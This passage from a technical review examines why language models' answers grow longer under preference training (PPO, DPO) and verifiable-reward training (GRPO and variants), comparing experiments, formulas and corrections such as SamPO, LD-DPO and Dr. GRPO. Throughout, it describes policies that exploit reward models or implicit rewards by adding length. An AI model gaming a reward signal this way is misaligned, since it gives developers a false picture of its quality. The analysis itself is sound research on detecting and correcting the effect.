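Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the usual KL penalty. On WebGPT, the stricter policy averaged 120 tokens, much closer to the SFT model's 100, and the non-length share was 15%. This figure is more trustworthy, but it comes from a policy that gained only 0.20 in reward. On Stack, the share was 57%, but the stricter policy still averaged 250 tokens, so the overlap problem remained. On RLCD, the share was 19%.

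Stack's share may also be high because the SFT model's answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had to gain much of its reward in ways other than adding length.

### Training on length alone

A second experiment asked whether a reward that ignores content could produce the same improvement. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

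Here len(y) is the answer's length and L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With the WebGPT target, a 100-token answer scores 0.64, a 156-token answer scores the maximum of 1, and a 230-token answer scores 0.53. The formula depends only on length, so 156 random tokens would score as high as a good answer of that length. Only the KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model's normal writing.

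They compared this policy with two others and with a training-free baseline that samples eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, a pool of prompted OpenAI models, judged each method's answers against ordinary SFT answers. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in parentheses.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
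| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on the length-only reward worked about as well as training on the learned reward models. Averaged over the datasets, both policies won 59.7% of their comparisons.

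Each win rate comes from 500 comparisons, too few to rule out a real difference between the two policies. The standard error of a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/500), or about 2.2 percentage points here, so the 95% interval around each win rate is about 4.4 points either way. That is narrow enough to show that both policies beat the SFT model on every dataset. The interval for the difference between two independent win rates is wider, at about six points either way. On WebGPT, the reward model's true advantage over the length-only reward could be anywhere from about minus four to eight points.

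Combining the three datasets narrows the interval for the average difference to about 3.5 points either way. The learned reward models may have been slightly better than the formula, but probably not much better.

### Does length explain the wins?

The obvious explanation is that the judges rewarded length, so any method of producing longer answers would succeed. Singhal and colleagues warn that their judges may have a length bias, so they rely more on the reward analysis. In *AlpacaFarm*'s tests, simulated annotators preferred the longer output 64% of the time, and people preferred it 62% of the time. A policy that almost always writes the longer answer could reach a 58% win rate if the same tendency held in its comparisons.

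The results on WebGPT and RLCD do not fit the interpretation that the judges simply favored longer answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won nearly as often as ordinary PPO, though its answers were about half as long. It also beat the longest-of-eight baseline by eight points with shorter answers. On RLCD, it beat that baseline by 12 points, again with shorter answers, and removing the KL penalty made answers much longer but lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%.

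Training on length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or rambling text is improbable under the SFT model, so the easiest way to write more may be to add description that is probable under that model. Choosing the longest of eight samples applies no such penalty and may select rambling answers.

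In the length-only experiment, both PPO policies may also have beaten the SFT model partly because their word choices were less random, whatever the reward measured. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between their SFT model and their reinforcement learning policy by tuning how long they trained the SFT model and its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. They also note that reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied. Comparing the PPO policies with a carefully tuned SFT model would test this explanation.

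On Stack, by contrast, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time, so added length was enough to reach that win rate. Yet Stack also had the largest non-length share of reward, at 53%. What the policy learned to earn that share did not help it win measurably more comparisons than the longest SFT answers did.

Shorter outputs could also win on Stack. A policy trained with the length-balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and the judges preferred it to ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons.

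Sample answers from WebGPT show why added length is hard to classify as good or bad. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet could separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed the options for a paragraph. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy began with the same idea, added safety concerns and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

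The experiment also made it easy for the length-only reward to do well. The WebGPT reward model had learned little beyond length, so a formula could match it without being very good. All the policies started from 7-billion-parameter models, and the reward models were trained on fewer than 20,000 pairs for WebGPT and at most 100,000 for Stack. The SFT models for WebGPT and RLCD also gave short answers, and a policy that starts with 59-token answers may well improve by explaining more.

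### Newer policies and reward models

Researchers still cite the result in general terms. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, summarizes it by saying that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF. More recent training runs do not support a claim that broad.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their reward model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose scores vary little with length among answers to the same prompt. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with a version of GRPO that reduces the reward for answers that are long relative to others for the same prompt. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run of ordinary GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter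 Qwen3 model that already followed instructions.

| Training run | Change in answer length | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | +9% | 4.3 to 61.2 (AlpacaEval, length-controlled) |
| Li and colleagues | +1% | 77.2 to 92.8 (Arena-Hard) |
| *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* | −44% | 59.4 to 77.1 (AlpacaEval, length-controlled) |

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is a regression estimate of how a model would do if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Stiennon and colleagues made a similar adjustment for summaries. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests that also uses an LLM judge.

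None of these papers repeats the length-only experiment, and their policies are about the same size as those from 2023, or smaller. Their results are therefore better evidence about newer reward models and starting models than about scale.

The run by Yin and colleagues has the largest gain, though its answers grew only from 668 to 729 tokens. But it started from a base model that had not yet learned to answer as a chat assistant, so much of the gain may come from learning that basic skill. A policy they trained only on math problems, with a verifiable reward and no reward model, reached 29.9 on the same measure. The reward model did add to this, since the policy trained with it scored 77.0 on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for length and formatting, compared with 62.8 for the math-trained policy.

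Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a policy can improve without writing more. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Their version of GRPO performed comparably, and its answers ended at 1,178 tokens.

In the third run, a judge's preference for long answers may have hidden part of the improvement, since such a judge would penalize the policy for nearly halving the length of its answers. The win rate rose by only 2.8 points without length control, from 69.4% to 72.2%, but by 17.7 points with it. The reward was still an imperfect guide, since later checkpoints earned more reward but scored lower on AlpacaEval.

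Differences in the starting models may explain much of the contrast with the 2023 results. The SFT models that Singhal and colleagues used on WebGPT and RLCD wrote answers of 100 tokens or fewer. The models in the 2026 runs already wrote long answers, so they had less to gain from adding text and, in one case, could apparently improve by removing it.

Length-controlled scores are less reliable when answer lengths differ greatly. *GIFT* (2025) compares a new training method with GRPO on models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. At the smaller size, the new method's answers averaged 4,291 tokens against GRPO's 2,203, and it scored 48.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval against GRPO's 35.3. The paper treats this as confirmation of better quality. But to compare the two policies at the same length, the regression has to estimate scores at lengths that at least one of them rarely produces.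 Non-length reward gain has the same problem on WebGPT.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter policies trained with different reward models. Four recent LLM judges favored the policy that wrote shorter responses by an average margin of 12.9%, so a preference for long answers cannot explain the result.

For models that reason before they answer, total length can be misleading. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses grew rapidly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The reward model scored only the final answer, so longer reasoning could raise the score only by changing that answer, not by looking thorough.

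## In preference training, is it the reward or the algorithm that lengthens answers?

The reward, or the labels behind it, largely determines whether answers become longer or shorter, and the algorithm affects by how much. Their effects are easiest to distinguish in PPO, because the reward model is separate from the procedure that trains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, and researchers disagree about whether its objective lengthens answers more than the labels alone would.

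### Changing PPO but keeping the reward model

Singhal and colleagues kept their reward models and changed PPO in four ways:

- They tripled the KL penalty by raising λ from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They scaled the reward, subtracting a running average of recent rewards and dividing by their standard deviation.
- They penalized length by adding (1 − length/N) × s to the reward, where N is a maximum length and s is the recent standard deviation of rewards.
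- They dropped answers above a length limit and put other answers from the same batch in their place.

Each cell gives the average length in tokens, followed by the win rate against standard PPO. A dash means the reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
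| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Long answers dropped | 127 (48%) | – | – |

On WebGPT, three of the changes removed most of the added length. With reward scaling, or with long answers dropped, the judges showed no significant preference between the resulting answers and those from standard PPO. But in every successful run, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO. On WebGPT, the reward was between −0.13 and −0.05 in these runs, compared with 0.25 for standard PPO and −0.45 for the SFT model.

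Singhal and colleagues attribute the longer answers to the reward models. When they penalized or dropped long answers during training, the reward often didn't rise at all, which suggests that length was the policy's main source of reward. When training did succeed, length still accounted for about the same share of the gain as it had without these changes. No change to PPO made answers shorter than the SFT model's, but using a length-balanced reward model did so on Stack.

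The lower rewards are weak evidence, since almost any restriction on an optimizer lowers the reward it reaches. The comparison also cannot rule out that PPO tends to lengthen answers under any reward, because all the reward models in it favored length. The Stack result is evidence against this, but it comes from one dataset, and the other changes to reward models had mixed effects. When the reward models were trained on randomly paired answers, the policy's answers shrank from 230 to 139 tokens on WebGPT but grew from 94 to 112 on RLCD.

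The objective itself explains why the strength of the KL penalty matters so much. The policy that maximizes it has an exact formula:

policy(y | x) = SFT(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

For each prompt, Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is r points higher than another's, the formula multiplies the odds of the policy writing it instead of the other by exp(r/λ). WebGPT's slight preference for longer answers corresponds to a lead of 0.23 points, which multiplies the odds by about 300 at λ = 0.04 and by about 7 at λ = 0.12. Real training stops far short of this ideal policy, but a slight preference in the labels can still become a strong one in the policy without any flaw specific to length.

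### The implicit reward in DPO

DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log (policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Here β plays the role of λ, and the reference is usually the SFT model. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel when DPO compares their rewards. Training then makes the remaining term, the implicit reward, higher for the labeled winner than for the loser.

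An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the implicit reward into a sum:

implicit reward = β × sum over tokens of log (policy probability / reference probability)

Suppose the log ratio averages 0.02 per token, so that the policy makes each token about 2% more probable than the reference model does. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of 2β, and a 300-token answer has 6β. With the common setting of β = 0.1, the longer answer's reward is 0.4 higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred, even though both answers have the same average log ratio.

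The effect reverses when the average log ratio is negative. At −0.02, the short answer has a reward of −2β and the long one −6β. The average can be negative on training data because DPO can lower the probabilities of both the winner and the loser, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes.

The sign of the log ratio is more predictable on the policy's own outputs, where its expected value is the KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained policies on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 human annotators. They measured a divergence of 0.018 per token for a DPO policy with 8 billion parameters and 0.033 for one with 0.5 billion. Each extra token therefore tends to add to the implicit reward of a policy's own answer, even if length had no influence on the labels.

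### Does DPO exploit its own reward?

This arithmetic complicates the best-known explanation of why DPO lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two public datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, winning answers averaged 79.6 tokens and losing ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as either. On the dialogue data, most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the training pairs.

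Park and colleagues then calculated implicit rewards and found little or no correlation between reward and length on the training answers. On the policies' own outputs, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68). They conclude that a DPO policy exploits its implicit reward on answers unlike those in the training data, much as a PPO policy can exploit a reward model.

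In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's new answers, so the policy can learn to write longer ones because they earn more reward. Park and colleagues' DPO policies are not fully comparable, because they learned only from a fixed set of pairs and nothing scored their new answers during training. DPO's implicit reward is also calculated from the policy's own probabilities, so the implicit reward of long answers rises by definition if training makes them more probable. The correlation between implicit reward and length therefore partly restates the lengthening it is supposed to explain. Even so, the policies wrote answers well outside the range of lengths in the training data, and an average difference of three or four tokens between preferred and rejected answers does not obviously account for that.

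A policy can exploit the implicit reward in the ordinary sense when developers use that reward to label new answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, sampled answers from a DPO-trained policy and labeled the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward for each prompt as winner and loser. The winners were 1,031 characters longer than the losers on average, although UltraFeedback, the public set of about 60,000 preference pairs used to train the policy, had almost no imbalance in length. Another round of DPO on the new pairs would teach the policy to write still longer answers, so Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.023 points per character from the reward before choosing winners. With this penalty, the winners were 21 characters shorter than the losers on average.

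### Does the objective itself depend on length?

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that biased labels are only part of the reason DPO lengthens answers. DPO's implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, so DPO overestimates the preferred answer's margin when that answer is longer and underestimates it when that answer is shorter. Their remedy, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, so that both sums have the same number of terms.

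The SamPO paper tested the argument on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before training. DPO raised this to 51.0 when the preferred answers were longer and lowered it to 40.6 when they were shorter. With SamPO, the model trained on shorter preferred answers scored 49.7. Unequal lengths can therefore seriously harm DPO training, but these scores measure accuracy and don't show whether the model's answers became longer.

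Lu and colleagues expect pairs with an overestimated lead to have more influence on training. This step in their argument conflicts with the formula for DPO's updates, which gives a pair less weight as the winner's lead grows because the policy has less left to learn from it. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) also points to a different mechanism. It compared 1,000 pairs and found a higher loss when the winner was longer. A higher loss means a smaller lead, not an overestimated one, but it also means a larger weight, so long winners could still dominate training. Negative log ratios on the training data would produce this higher loss for longer winners.

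In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) derive a dependence on length in another way. They start from the fact that a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, and calculate how sensitive the loss is to the probabilities of the two answers:

sensitivity to winner / sensitivity to loser = probability of loser / probability of winner

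When the winner is longer, this ratio is usually large, and they infer that DPO mainly makes the winner more probable. When the loser is longer, DPO mainly makes the loser less probable, which need not make the short winner more probable. Overall, answers would get longer.

The imbalance disappears if we use log-probabilities. The loss is very sensitive to an absolute change in a tiny probability, but a parameter update changes a tiny probability by only a tiny amount. The two effects cancel, so the loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. This leaves the effect that Lu and colleagues describe, in which the longer answer contributes more tokens to each update.

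The experimental results are stronger evidence than the derivation. Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the part of the longer answer in each pair that extends past the length of the shorter one. They trained six models on UltraFeedback. Ordinary DPO made the models' answers to AlpacaEval's prompts 8% to 41% longer than before training. With LD-DPO, all six models gave shorter answers than before training, and the length-controlled win rates were higher than with ordinary DPO.

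Changing the objective can therefore prevent lengthening without any change to the labels. As further evidence, *AdaDPO* (2026) rebalances DPO's updates and produced shorter answers than DPO in 12 of 16 combinations of settings. But neither result shows that the original objective caused the lengthening, because giving extra tokens less weight also weakens whatever the model learns about them from the labels, including a preference for longer answers.

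### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One test would be to train with DPO on pairs of answers with the same number of tokens. SamPO and LD-DPO would then be identical to ordinary DPO, and the mechanisms that Lu, Liu and their colleagues propose could not operate. If the policy's answers still got longer, it would probably have learned to favor a quality such as detail and applied that preference beyond the range of lengths in its training data. Park and colleagues' account allows for this.

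In a second set of pairs, the two answers would differ in length, but length would be unrelated to which answer is better. If answers grew only after training on this set, that would point to the objective. All runs would need the same starting model and settings, because these can change the result. Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO, but its average answer grew by one token in one study and by 67 in the other.

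The DPO objective probably cannot create a preference for length on its own, though it can enlarge or distort a preference already present in the labels. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight. If a coin toss chose the winners, DPO would raise and lower the probability of each answer equally often, and the effects would cancel on average whatever the lengths.

UltraFeedback looks like a rough version of the second set, because longer and shorter answers win about equally often. Liu and colleagues' models still wrote longer answers after DPO, which seems to point to the objective as the cause, but the data could still contribute even when lengths are balanced. In an analysis cited in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues identify two ways DPO can learn to rely on an irrelevant feature. The winners may have more of it on average, or it may be correlated with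 real quality. Balancing lengths removes only the average difference.

DPO can also shorten answers when the training data has the opposite imbalance. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a set of stories, using pairs in which the winners were short and the losers long. DPO made the model's outputs shorter, and SamPO reduced them to two words, such as "Answer: X." When they swapped the winner and loser in pairs whose longer answer was also correct, outputs reached about 200 words. In both cases, length moved toward that of the preferred answers, though the size of the changes may not carry over to chat because multiple-choice questions need only a short answer.

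SamPO also helps test whether the sum lengthens answers, because it removes the extra terms without changing the labels. If those terms are the main cause of lengthening, answers should stay close to their original length after training with SamPO.

| Study | Model and data | Before training | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 375 |
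| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 326 | 393 | 368 |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, MultiPref | 289 | 385 | 421 |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, MultiPref | 310 | 378 | 383 |

SamPO prevented 30% of the growth for Tulu 2 and 37% for Liu and colleagues' Llama model, but none on MultiPref. Its largest effect was on Anthropic's dialogue data, where Lu and colleagues' answers averaged 113 tokens with SamPO and 250 with DPO. On Reddit summaries, SamPO produced longer outputs than DPO. The extra terms seem to contribute to the growth in some runs, but they do not explain most of the growth in this table.

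### Equal preferences with unequal effects

Ferrara and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that the labels don't fully explain the lengthening either. MultiPref's annotators preferred the longer answer about 73% of the time when it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. When only one answer used Markdown formatting, they also preferred that answer about 73% of the time. After DPO, the smaller model's answers were 33% longer and the larger model's 22% longer, but the share of answers with Markdown changed by no more than the random variation between runs.

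A contribution from the sum could explain why only length grew, but so could the differences between length and Markdown. A policy can keep adding tokens, while an answer either contains Markdown or does not, and more than half of the answers already contained it before training. The researchers also adjusted the Markdown rate for length, which removes any formatting that came with longer answers.

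Their own method uses a separate parameter for the annotators' preference for length, and the policy does not include that parameter. This removed about half of the lengthening. The other half could come from the objective, from useful content in longer answers, or from preferences between answers that differ by less than the 1.5 threshold.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels would be the same whether longer answers were truly better or all annotators overrated them by the same amount, so more labels of the same kind would not fully resolve which is true. Someone has to decide how much length the policy should keep, or bring in judgments from annotators known to be unbiased.

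### Controlling length without settling the cause

Developers can limit the growth in length without knowing its exact source, but strong corrections have side effects. Park and colleagues added a term to DPO that raises the longer answer's score by α points per extra token. With α = 0.01, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer starts one point ahead, so the policy learns less from that pair. On the dialogue data, the modified version won almost 20% more comparisons than a standard DPO run with answers of similar length. Its win rate also kept improving during training, while that of standard DPO peaked early. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO learns length first and then fails to learn subtler preferences.

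On MultiPref, the same correction at α = 0.005 removed 77% to 89% of the growth, but Ferrara and colleagues found that the policy's implicit reward then favored shorter answers. At α = 0.02, the smaller model's answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half their original length. The share with Markdown rose from 58% to 70%, so suppressing length had strengthened another superficial preference. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that a length-normalized loss reduced the length problem in DPO, but that differences in style remained an easy shortcut.

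A correction that looks harmful at first can also help later. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that the preferred answers in its unfiltered preference data tended to be longer. Controlling length during DPO made the model's answers much shorter but lowered its benchmark scores. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, however, the model that started from the length-controlled version performed better.

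## Why do answers grow when only a correct result is rewarded?

In preference training, the labels may favor long answers. Training on math problems with a verifiable reward removes that possibility, because an answer typically scores 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever its length. Answers often get longer anyway. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying GRPO directly to a base model. Its answers grew longer throughout training.

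There are two main explanations. Longer reasoning may lead to more correct answers, in which case rewarding correctness also rewards length. Or the growth may come from the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. Evidence supports both, and in some training runs the loss function seems to have made answers shorter.

### Does longer reasoning find more correct answers?

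A model that writes out more steps has more chances to fix a mistake or try another method. If the extra steps turn some wrong answers into correct ones, training will make long answers more likely even if the algorithm has no flaw.

*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives some support for this. Its experiments used PPO with a KL penalty, which tends to lower the total reward of longer answers because every token can add to the divergence. Adding a length bonus consistently produced longer answers and better reasoning, while training without it worked in only some settings.

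In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that better reasoning fully explains why answers grow longer. R1-Zero's base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, although observers had taken R1-Zero's longer answers as a sign that it had learned to reflect on its own work. R1-Zero did reflect more often than the base model, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

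Wrong answers also tend to be longer than correct ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Its correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. Wrong answers were longer on average for all four models they tested, on all three benchmarks. But these averages pool easy and hard problems, so they don't show that a shorter attempt at the same problem would have done better.

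Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that answers grow because longer reasoning succeeds more often. They trained the same small model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, even after extensive sampling. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, but answers still grew longer as the loss fell. Four problems are a small sample, but longer reasoning can't have earned a higher reward when no answer was correct, so the growth probably came from the algorithm.

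### The division by length in GRPO

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G answers and gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. It then calculates the answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training maximizes the average of the following quantity over all prompts:

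(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(wᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

|yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio wᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single round of updates. Some versions also subtract a KL penalty.

At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token has weight Aᵢ/|yᵢ|, apart from the factor 1/G that all answers share. Suppose one of four answers is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. A wrong answer of 200 tokens is then penalized by about 0.0029 per token, and one of 2,000 tokens by about 0.00029.

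Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this division by length biases training. Among wrong answers it favors long ones, because their penalty per token is weaker, and among correct answers it favors short ones, because their reward per token is higher.

Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more tokens to sum, so the numerator grows with the denominator. This is true of the value of the loss, but the argument about the update still holds. As in DPO, summing over tokens gives the log-probability of the whole answer, so the sum produces the ordinary update for that answer, and the division then shrinks it. At the start of an update, GRPO changes the policy as if the wrong answer of 200 tokens had an advantage of −0.0029 and the one of 2,000 tokens had −0.00029.

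Fatemi and colleagues agree that GRPO encourages longer answers when the advantage is negative, but give a different reason. They prove that lowering the probability of the stop symbol at the end of a wrong answer reduces the loss, so the policy becomes less likely to stop there. But the same update also lowers the probability of the answer's earlier tokens, and at each of those the policy had chosen to continue. The proof therefore does not establish the net effect on length.

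### What happened without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right." It divides by a constant instead of by each answer's length, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25, and every token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty whether the answer has 200 tokens or 2,000.

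Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition math problems using GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew along with the reward in both runs, which fits the idea that some extra reasoning is useful. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and its wrong answers on five math benchmarks were substantially shorter than GRPO's. The researchers report that Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance.

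They emphasize that wrong answers become shorter. Their argument predicts that correct answers will become longer, because removing the division by length also removes an incentive to keep them short. The experiment also dropped the standard deviation at the same time, which gives less weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves and could affect length too.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tracked the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. They trained a model of the same size on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer. When they trained only on correct answers, correct answers stayed about the same length, and wrong answers were about as long.

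This suggests that learning from wrong answers causes much of the growth, although the version trained only on correct answers also learned less, solving 53.6% of the test puzzles compared with 71.4% for GRPO. Selection may also contribute, because as a policy improves, its remaining mistakes come increasingly from the hardest problems. The average wrong answer can therefore get longer even if the answers to each problem don't.

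### The same division in PPO code

Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by the answer's length, although PPO's formula adds up the terms for an answer's tokens without dividing by their number. The division may therefore still be a cause of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, even though other groups had reproduced that growth with PPO.

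The mismatch between formula and code is older than GRPO. Programmers may have carried the habit over from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over a block divides by a constant, which does no harm. In reinforcement learning, answers differ in length, so the divisor changes from one answer to the next.

The division also explains a result that Fatemi and colleagues present as a general property of reinforcement learning. PPO usually gives most of the credit or blame to the last tokens of an answer. With the common decay factor of 0.95, each token gets 95% as much as the one after it. If the final reward differs from the expected reward by R, the total over all tokens is about R/(1 − 0.95), or 20R, for any answer longer than about a hundred tokens. Averaging over T tokens gives

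average = 20R / T

When the reward R is negative, a longer answer has a smaller loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long answers when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive. This dependence on length comes entirely from dividing by the answer's length, T, since the total before division, 20R, is the same at any length. Their result applies to PPO as programmers usually implement it, and it supports the argument by Liu, Chen and colleagues more than it contradicts it.

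### Two different effects called length bias

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO from 2025, adds up the terms for all tokens in a group and divides once by the total number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer then gets the same penalty however long the answer is, as in Dr. GRPO. But a long answer has more total influence on the update because it has more tokens, much as in DPO.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares these two ways of averaging and proposes a third. The new method averages over all tokens of the correct answers and, separately, over all tokens of the wrong ones. It then weights each average by the number of answers in its set.

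The table compares the methods on an invented group of four answers. Each cell gives the weight per token, then the total for the answer. All figures omit GRPO's common factor of 1/4 and use the same scale.

| Answer | Average within each answer (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.00433 (+1.73) | +0.00231 (+0.92) | +0.00433 (+1.73) |
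| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.00289 (−0.58) | −0.00077 (−0.15) | −0.00067 (−0.13) |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.00144 (−0.58) | −0.00077 (−0.31) | −0.00067 (−0.27) |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.00029 (−0.58) | −0.00077 (−1.54) | −0.00067 (−1.33) |

GRPO penalizes the longest wrong answer least per token. DAPO gives that answer ten times the total weight of the shortest one, and the three wrong answers together outweigh the correct answer by 2.00 to 0.92. Researchers call both effects length bias, although correcting one brings back the other.

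In *EviRover*, for example, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the term for averaging over all tokens. They trained an agent that inspects images and searches the web, and switched to averaging within each answer so that a few very long attempts would not dominate the updates. That dominance is a different problem from answers getting longer.

In the practitioner's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) confuses averaging over all tokens with averaging within each answer. One chapter correctly explains that Dr. GRPO keeps the penalty for a wrong answer from being diluted by the answer's length. A later chapter attributes this dilution to averaging over all tokens, where it doesn't occur. Verma then advises readers whose models' answers grow without becoming more accurate to average within each answer instead. Dr. GRPO was designed to replace that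 method, so the advice could make wrong answers even longer.

Whether averaging over all tokens counts as a bias depends on the goal. The standard derivation for maximizing expected reward sums one term per token, so a longer answer should contribute more terms. Dr. GRPO follows that derivation. If the goal is for every answer to have equal influence on the update, or for correct and wrong answers to balance, averaging over all tokens does not achieve it.

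Balanced Aggregation restores the balance between correct and wrong answers, as the totals in the table show. It also gives all wrong answers in a group the same penalty per token. But that penalty would still shrink if they all became longer, so some of the effect that Liu, Chen and colleagues describe remains.

Huang and colleagues used each method to train two models on two sets of math problems. At the end of training, Balanced Aggregation had the highest average accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and problem set. It led the next best method by 2.1 percentage points in one of the three and by only 0.3 in the other two. Neither of the older methods was consistently better than the other. These results concern accuracy and stability, and do not establish which method makes answers longer.

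### When the loss function shortens answers

The division by length favors short answers among the correct ones, so it can also make answers shorter overall. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, observed this with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO. GSPO replaces the separate ratios for each token with a single ratio for the whole answer:

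s = (probability under the current policy / probability under the old policy)^(1/|y|)

The exponent brings division by length back into the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, changing only the loss function between runs. Its answers became longer with GRPO and much shorter with GSPO.

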